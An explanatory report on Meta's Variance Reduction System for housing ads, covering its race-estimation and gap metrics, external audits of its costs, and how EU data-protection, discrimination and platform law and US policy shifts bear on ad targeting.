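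Meta first determines the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. It then calculates each group's eligible share, which is the group's share of all the ads these people saw. If women are half of the audience but see 60% of the ads, their eligible share is 60%. The system therefore does not correct for differences in how much each group uses Meta or in whom the advertiser targeted.

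Users report their own sex, while Meta estimates race from surname and postal area, using census statistics. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and Black people are twice as likely as white people to live in a certain area. The odds that someone with that surname in that area is Black are 80 to 60, which is a probability of 57%. Because this is above 50%, Meta counts the person as Black. In an area where Black and white people are equally likely to live, the probability would be 40%, and Meta would count the person as white.

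As the ad runs, Meta counts how many impressions each group gets and measures the gap, which it calls variance:

gap = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − actual share|.

Suppose white, Black, Hispanic and other users make up 60%, 15%, 15% and 10% of the eligible audience but receive 70%, 9%, 12% and 9% of the impressions. The differences add up to 20 points, and the gap is half that total, or 10%. Moving a tenth of the impressions between groups would close it.

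Finally, software decides whether to raise the ad's bid for each person who might see it. It receives a numerical summary of the person's behaviour and a list of the groups the ad has reached too little so far, but not the person's sex or race. During training, it learns which behaviour histories tend to belong to each group by comparing batches of impressions with each batch's totals by group. The system therefore corrects the skew with behavioural proxies for sex and race, the same kind of proxies that help cause it.

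One model makes this decision for sex and another for race, and the system raises the bid only if both agree. To raise it, the system multiplies the part of the ad's total that comes from the advertiser's bid. For example, an ad with 20 cents from the bid and 2 cents from the quality term loses to a rival with a total of 25 cents. Multiplying the bid part by 1.2 raises the ad's total to 26 cents, so it wins.

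Meta tested two ways of adjusting bids for two weeks. The first only raised bids, and it cut the number of ads with a gap above 10% by 54% for sex and 30% for estimated race. The second also lowered bids whenever it didn't raise them, and it cut the number by 76% and 54%. Meta's simulations had predicted cuts of 92% and 68% for the second version, which is a reason to be cautious about remedies that researchers have only simulated. Timmaraju and colleagues give no figures for lost revenue, lost clicks or higher costs to advertisers, although an A/B test is well suited to measuring them.

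### Whether Meta met its targets

The settlement set targets for the percentage of housing ads with small gaps. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that Meta met all eight between May and August 2024.

| Gap | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Achieved | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
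| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid with the government's consent, got exactly the same percentages as Meta. But it recalculated them from totals that Meta supplied, so the match is weaker confirmation than it seems. About one in seven of the larger ads still had a gap above 10% by estimated race.

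Meta could also meet the targets in ways that help few people. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Basileal Imana and colleagues point out that the targets count impressions rather than people. If Meta showed an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the measured gap between the sexes could be zero. The targets also give a small ad the same weight as a large one. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though the researchers don't show that it did.

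### What the system costs advertisers

Imana and colleagues also tested the system by running their own ads. Meta may reject housing ads that advertisers don't declare as such, so the researchers couldn't run a real housing ad without the system. They used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and ran each one once as an ordinary ad and once declared as housing, which should switch the system on. There were 36 pairs, half testing race and half testing sex. Each ad ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 and an audience list with equal numbers of Black and white women and men.

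Without the system, the gap by race was above 10% in all 18 tests. With it, the gap was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The gap by sex was below 5% in 15 of 18 tests even without the system, so there was less to correct.

Across all 36 pairs, the system reduced the number of people each ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. A landlord with a fixed budget would therefore reach about 90 people for every 100 reached without the system.

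People outside the favoured group sometimes lost access too. The researchers looked more closely at six tests of the hair-product ad, which tended to reach Black women. In four of them, the system reduced reach in both of the groups compared. Upturn, a US technology and justice organisation, also warns in its explainer *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) that Meta can meet its targets by levelling down. Lowering bids made the system more effective in Meta's own test, but may also contribute to this problem.

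These estimates have some weaknesses. The researchers couldn't see the eligible shares, so they used the average result of the ads with the system on, which makes those ads' gaps look smaller. This probably matters little, because the averages were close to the make-up of the audience that Meta had matched to real accounts. The two ads in each pair went to different people so that they wouldn't compete with each other, but this meant they faced different rival bids. The costs may also differ for campaigns with budgets much larger than $20.

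The same researchers also tested a simpler method, which divided the $20 equally between four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most of 36 comparisons with Meta's system, it reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal reach. If an impression costs 2 cents for men and 4 cents for women, $10 for each group buys 500 impressions for men and 250 for women. Most advertisers don't know their audience's race, so Meta would have to divide the budget for them using its estimates of race.

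Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against Meta, told ProPublica that eliminating algorithmic bias had always been a question of will rather than feasibility. The outside tests partly support him. Meta reduced the skew considerably once it had to, and some of the extra cost seems to come from the method it chose.

### Job and credit ads, and the end of the settlement

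Meta also promised to use the system for job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't cover. Imana and colleagues tested this by declaring the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad. Black users made up 60 to 65% of the audience for the ordinary ad, 55 to 60% when it was declared as a job or credit ad, and 43 to 44% when it was declared as a housing ad. This was only one ad, shown to three audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary version did much less than the one for housing ads.

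Court oversight of the housing system was due to run until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. The January 2025 version of the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, lists five Guidehouse reports, but it is too early to show whether Meta kept the system running after the settlement ended, or with what targets. The results for job and credit ads are a reason not to assume that Meta would keep correcting housing ads as strongly without a legal duty. Outsiders could check by repeating the 36 paired tests, which would cost only about $1,440 in ads.

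### Why testing needs sensitive data

A platform can't tell whether an ad reaches too few Black people without some information about who is Black. Privacy rules discourage companies from collecting such data, and for good reason, since someone could steal it or use it to discriminate. According to Guidehouse, Meta keeps neither reported nor estimated race in its user database. When it needs totals by race, it estimates users' race and adds random noise to the totals so nobody can work out an individual's estimated race.

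Errors in these estimates can hide discrimination. Suppose half of an ad's eligible audience is Black and half is white, but white people get 700 of its 1,000 impressions. The true gap is 20%. If the estimates are right 80% of the time for both groups, Meta will count 380 impressions as going to Black people: 240 of the 300 that did, plus 140 of the 700 that went to white people. The measured gap is therefore 12%. With the same error rate, an ad with a true gap of 16% would have a measured gap of 9.6% and pass the 10% test.

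The added noise matters most for ads with few impressions. Meta adds it separately to each batch of impressions, so it partly cancels out across batches. If the noise in a group's count has a standard deviation of 10 in each batch of 100 impressions, it is about 6% of the total for an ad with 300 impressions, but only 0.6% for one with 30,000. Guidehouse found that noise could make some small ads look more balanced than they were, and that the results were sensitive to the 50% cut-off for estimating race. It still judged both methods reasonable and confirmed that Meta had met its targets.

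Imana and colleagues question whether the noise is worth having. Anyone who knows a person's surname and postal area can make the same estimate of race, and Meta shares the totals only with a reviewer. The noise also makes the system harder to check, because Meta could attribute a discrepancy to it.

Outside auditors need sensitive data too. For their tests by race, Imana and colleagues used public voter records to infer viewers' race from their location, as Ali and colleagues had done. This would be much harder where such records don't list race.

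A platform could reduce the problem without storing everyone's race. It could ask a random sample of users to tell an independent auditor their race, and the auditor would use the answers to measure how often the estimates were wrong. In the example above, an auditor who knew the estimates were right 80% of the time could correct the 12% gap to 20%. The correction would still be approximate, because people who agree to answer may differ from those who refuse.

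### Which costs are measured

The best-measured costs are those to advertisers under Meta's system, which were measured in real auctions, but only for small ads. Costs to platforms are mostly estimated with models. An advertiser with a $20 budget may spend all of it whether or not the system is on, so the system could reduce the number of people the ad reaches without changing Meta's revenue. Meta would lose revenue if advertisers responded by spending less, but an outside test with fixed budgets can't measure that.

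The effect on engagement and on users is unknown. The outside tests measured how many people each ad reached, not how many clicked on it or, for a real housing ad, contacted the landlord. The cost per enquiry could rise by more than 12% if the system shows housing ads to people who aren't looking for a home, but it could rise by less, or fall, if the system reaches interested people whom the ordinary software would have missed. Meta could find out by switching the system off for a random sample of housing ads and comparing enquiries from each group.

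## How law weighs the benefits against the risks

A legal settlement required Meta to build its correction for housing ads. Two bodies of law limit what platforms do with profiles. Data protection law governs whether a company may use someone's data for a given purpose, and discrimination law governs what happens when the results are worse for one group. Both include tests that weigh benefits against harms, but a company can meet the requirements of one body of law and still violate the other.

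### Legitimate interests and consent

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data. Three grounds matter most for profiling: the user has consented, the company needs the data to carry out a contract with her, or the company has a legitimate interest that outweighs hers.

The legitimate-interests ground is an explicit balancing test. The company must have a lawful aim, such as earning money from ads. It must also need the data for that aim, so it fails the test if something less intrusive would work about as well. The user's interests and rights must not override the company's, which depends partly on what the user could reasonably expect. Experiments can help show whether the data is needed. For example, the German news algorithm improved little after about 50 visits, so a publisher would struggle to show that it needs a record of a thousand visits.

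The leading case began when Germany's competition authority told Facebook to stop combining data from its own service with data from other websites and apps without users' consent. In *Case C-252/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected two of Meta's legal grounds for using this data to personalise ads. It held that a contract with users justifies only processing that is objectively indispensable to the service, and doubted that personalised content on a social network met that standard, however useful it was.

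On legitimate interests, the judges accepted that personalised advertising can be a lawful aim, but held that users' interests prevailed in this case. According to the law firm William Fry, they reasoned that users would not reasonably expect such extensive processing for ads without their consent, even though Facebook is free. The judges also noted that the processing involved potentially unlimited data and could make people feel constantly watched.

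Commentators disagreed about how far the ruling went. Fortune (2023) called this part the "real bombshell", while Truth on the Market's *The CJEU’s Decision in Meta’s Competition Case* (2023) criticised early reports that the Court had ordered Facebook to ask for consent. The Court was interpreting the law for a German court, and the tracking it considered was unusually extensive. A bookshop that recommends novels from a customer's past orders has a much better case. Still, in October 2023 the European Data Protection Board called for a ban on Meta's use of either ground for behavioural advertising anywhere in the European Economic Area, which left consent as Meta's remaining option.

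The Court struck this balance without estimating how much profiling benefited anyone. Evidence that offsite data makes ads more effective would strengthen the company's case, but it would not change what users expect when they sign up.

Consent must be freely given, specific and informed. The Court held that people can validly consent even to a dominant company, but that its dominance makes it harder for the company to prove the choice was free. Users must be able to refuse processing that the service doesn't need without losing the service. The company must offer those who refuse an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Those words later became central to the dispute over whether Meta could charge people who refuse tracking.

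### Sensitive data

For some kinds of data, a legitimate interest is not enough. The GDPR generally forbids companies from processing data that reveals race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The Court held in the Meta case that a record of website visits can fall under this rule if it reveals such information, even if the information is wrong or the company wasn't looking for it. A record showing that someone follows a halal cookery channel might therefore be covered.

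Sex and age are not on the list, so the rule gives the clerk no special protection against a platform that uses her sex to decide whether to show her a job ad. She has to rely on discrimination law instead.

Even when users consent, a platform may not use their data without limit. In a 2024 case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the Court held that a social network may not use all its data for targeted advertising without limits on how long it keeps the data or what kinds it uses. The German experiment suggested that, on a news site, a time limit need not greatly reduce the benefits of profiling for frequent readers.

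### Fixed limits in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act sets some limits in advance instead of weighing benefits against risks case by case. Online platforms may not show ads based on profiling that uses the GDPR's sensitive categories of data, even to people who would agree to it. Nor may they show ads based on any profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. These bans don't cover other advertising, so a platform can still show a 15-year-old an ad for trainers beside a video about running.

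Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. They must also assess risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, and keep public archives of their ads.

The option of a feed without profiling lets users weigh the benefits and risks themselves. People spend less time on chronological feeds, so platforms have a reason to make the option hard to find or keep. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled in the group's favour and ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to preserve users' choice when they closed the app. Meta said it would appeal.

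### Paying or consenting

The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies whose services connect businesses with their customers. A gatekeeper needs a person's consent to combine their data across its services. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) explains that people who refuse must get a less personalised but equivalent alternative.

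In November 2023, Meta asked Europeans to either agree to personalised ads or pay for a subscription without ads. Meta argued that the EU Court of Justice had allowed this when it mentioned a fee in an earlier ruling. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million, finding that the choice breached the Digital Markets Act. Neither option was a free service with less profiling, so people who didn't mind ads but disliked tracking had to pay for the ad-free subscription.

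By then Meta had added a free option with less personalised ads. Chan (2024), in *Worried about creepy ads on Instagram and Facebook?*, reported that Meta also cut the subscription price. Meta said the new ads would depend on what a person was viewing in that session, plus a few details such as age, sex and location. The option reduced tracking but still used age and sex, two of the characteristics most relevant to discrimination. Among users who chose the option, an employer's ad could still reach mostly men.

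The European Commission announced in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) that users would be able to choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for more limited personalisation. It described this as the first such choice on Meta's social networks, which implies that it did not consider the 2024 version good enough. LexisNexis reports that a spokesman called the undertaking a very good step forward but said it did not automatically close the case. He declined to explain how the new offer improved on the old one.

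Meta's calls with financial analysts give only a rough idea of how the rollout affected revenue. In the *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said that Europeans would see the new screens within days. She argued that the changes went far beyond what the Act requires and said that Meta was continuing its appeal. In April, in the *First Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), she expected the changes to affect revenue more in the second quarter than in the first, because they would apply for the whole quarter. By July the option was fully available. In the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), Li named it as one of several reasons revenue growth might slow, but gave no figure.

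PPC Land reports that Meta's European ad revenue was $10.85 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 18% of its worldwide ad revenue. If a third of that European revenue came from people who now choose less personalised ads, and they bring in 30% less than before, Meta would lose about $1.1 billion a quarter, or just under 2% of its worldwide ad revenue. The one-third and 30% figures are invented for illustration, and Meta's European figures include countries outside the EU. But other growth could easily mask a loss of this size. Meta's total revenue for the third quarter was $64.6 billion, above its forecast of $61 to 64 billion.

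Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret without knowing how many people chose the new option. A small loss could mean that detailed profiles add little, or that few people switched.

### Changes under discussion in the EU

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would let people refuse cookies with one click, stop websites from asking again for six months, and eventually let browsers send people's choices to websites automatically. People could then refuse much more often, since many now accept tracking just to close the banner.

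The package would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for a company that can't reasonably identify the person behind it. Data protection authorities objected to this. The change could affect ad companies that recognise a browser only by a code, although they can still use that code to treat the person behind it differently. The amendments take effect only once the European Parliament and national governments agree on a text.

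The Commission also planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026. This consumer law is meant to address manipulative interfaces, addictive design and personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities. It could therefore cover harms that data protection law handles poorly, such as when people find it hard to stop watching a feed they have agreed to.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

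Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. For example, an employer might tell a platform to show a job ad only to men. The employer usually can't defend this by pointing to its benefits, with narrow exceptions such as casting a man in a male role.

Indirect discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate impact, arises when a practice looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The law does allow a defence here. Under the UK's Equality Act, the practice must be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". EU law similarly requires the means to be appropriate and necessary.

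If a platform shows an ad for a bookkeeping job to whoever is most likely to click, and 75% of the people who see it are men, the rule is neutral on its face but women are less likely to learn about the job. The platform can say that it aims to show people relevant ads and give employers value for money, which is probably legitimate. It is harder to decide whether the platform could achieve this with less harm to women.

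The outside tests of Meta's system for US housing ads are evidence that it could, at some extra cost to advertisers. A platform could reply that the tests used small budgets and that job ads may behave differently. But the extra cost alone would not be a sufficient defence, because the Court of Justice held in a 1998 case that an employer can't justify indirect sex discrimination solely because avoiding it would be more expensive.

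The rules on proof also matter, because outsiders can't observe the ad auction. In EU sex discrimination law, once a complainant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the other side, which must show there was none. Figures on who was shown an ad can trigger this shift even if nobody outside the platform knows whether clicks, prices or something else caused the imbalance.

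### The Dutch and French findings on Facebook

Global Witness's tests of job ads led to two such findings. In an early round in 2021, the group let Facebook choose who in the UK saw each ad. Men made up 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics, and women 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses. The group later ran tests in other countries, including the Netherlands and France, and complained to equality bodies there with local women's organisations.

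In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had made a prohibited distinction by sex when showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users. In October 2025, the Défenseur des droits, France's equality and rights ombudsman, found that Facebook's system for delivering job ads treated users differently by sex and amounted to indirect discrimination. The ombudsman gave Meta three months to explain what it would do. Meta rejected the French finding.

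Both bodies directed their findings at the platform, even though the advertisers had used neutral settings. This matters because an employer that asks to reach everyone may not know who sees its ad. But neither body is a court or can force Meta to change its software, and a court might weigh Meta's defence differently.

The findings also don't show how many women missed a job they wanted. Discrimination law doesn't always require that evidence, because a practice can be unlawful if it puts a group at a disadvantage in access to work. The test with equally qualified delivery drivers supports treating the skew as a disadvantage, though it could not rule out differences in interest.

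### The US settlement and later cases

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled the same day. The department alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. It objected to the options that let advertisers target by protected characteristics, the tool for finding similar audiences, and the delivery software itself. Meta agreed to stop using the audience tool for housing ads, build the Variance Reduction System, and pay $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Act. The required changes and the court's supervision mattered more than the fine, which was trivial for a company of Meta's size. Because the case ended in a settlement, no judge ruled on whether skewed delivery is illegal.

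In a later private case, Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman, argued that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. In 2023 a California appeals court let her claim proceed under state law. Facebook relied on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for content that others create. The judges held that Section 230 did not block her claim at that stage, because Facebook had allegedly designed and used the tools that decided who saw the ads.

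In 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, DC, over how it delivers ads for for-profit colleges. Researchers had found that this practice could steer Black users toward these colleges. A judge allowed that case to go ahead too. These rulings mean only that the claims were strong enough to continue, so they are weaker evidence than a judgment after trial.

Another plaintiff failed because she couldn't show harm. Neuhtah Opiotennione, an older woman looking for a flat, sued property companies that had allegedly excluded people her age from their Facebook ads. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that she had no right to sue, because missing the ads did not by itself show a personal injury. People who never see an ad will often face this problem, because they don't know what they missed. Even with the delivery records, they may not be able to show that they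 would have applied.

### The change in US federal policy

In disparate-impact cases under US employment law, the complainant must first show that a practice causes unequal results. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the complainant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. This test also weighs benefits against harm, but it puts more of the burden of finding an alternative on the complainant than the EU test does.

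In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the order, this liability pushes employers to consider race and to balance their workforces racially, even when nobody has discriminated on purpose. Supporters of disparate-impact rules reply that intent is often impossible to prove, particularly when software makes the decision.

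Agencies then moved away from disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. In November the consumer finance regulator moved to end the use of disparate impact in credit, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to remove its own rule.

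An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it. Individuals can still sue under both laws, and states can enforce their own. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. Federal agencies can still pursue intentional discrimination, which might include software that uses sex or race directly to choose an audience. But they are now least likely to challenge skew that arises from click predictions or rival bids. The new policy gave the government little reason to extend court supervision of Meta's housing system.

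### Four positions on what the rules should be

Some critics want to ban profiling for advertising. In 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to phase out targeted ads based on pervasive tracking. Supporters of a ban can cite how easily Facebook likes reveal race and sexual orientation, the finding that products in targeted ads cost more than similar ones found by searching, and the lowest estimate of what cookies add to publishers' revenue. Opponents rely on the randomised tests, which found that publishers lose much more than that estimate without cookies, and on the higher cost of gaining customers without purchase data. A ban would remove many of the predictions that skew who sees an ad, but ads chosen to suit the page would still reach unequal audiences. For example, a job ad beside football results would probably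 reach mostly men.

A narrower proposal is to forbid profiling only for ads about jobs, housing and credit. It rests on audits that found skew in such ads, and on the argument that missing an ad for a home matters more than missing a recommendation for an album. It would keep the benefits of profiling in music, news and shopping. Removing advertisers' targeting options did little to reduce skew at Facebook. A rule that also covered how the platform chooses who sees each ad would work better, but it would prevent the platform from using a person's accounting lessons to show her a bookkeeping job. Legislators would also have to decide whether to include ads for education and insurance, which have already led to lawsuits.

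People differ in how much they value personalisation and how much they mind tracking, and consent lets those who want personalised ads keep them. Supporters of consent can point to Facebook's ad-replacement experiment, in which people used the service somewhat less when they got ads meant for others. Critics cite the evidence that defaults and wording strongly affect what people choose. Consent also works poorly when the harm comes from other people's data or from the design of the ad auction. A woman who refuses tracking may still miss a job ad because shoe shops pay more to reach women, and even if she accepts it, she can't know which job ads she won't see.

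The last approach is to let companies use profiles but require them to measure the results and correct unjustified gaps. The evidence comes mainly from Meta's housing system, which met its targets and reduced skew in outside tests. Supporters can argue that this approach deals with the harm directly and preserves more of the benefit than a ban. Opponents worry that platforms will have to process more sensitive data, and that targets can lead to levelling down. Another objection, made in the executive order, is that companies will end up treating people according to race to reach the right totals. That objection applies to some extent to Meta's system, though the ordinary auction can rely on the same proxies for race.

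Regulators who choose this approach also have to decide what a fair audience is. Under its settlement, Meta compared an ad's actual audience with the people who could have seen it. An employer advertising a forestry job might prefer to compare the ad's audience with the people who are qualified or interested, but using existing applicants as the benchmark would build past discrimination into the target.
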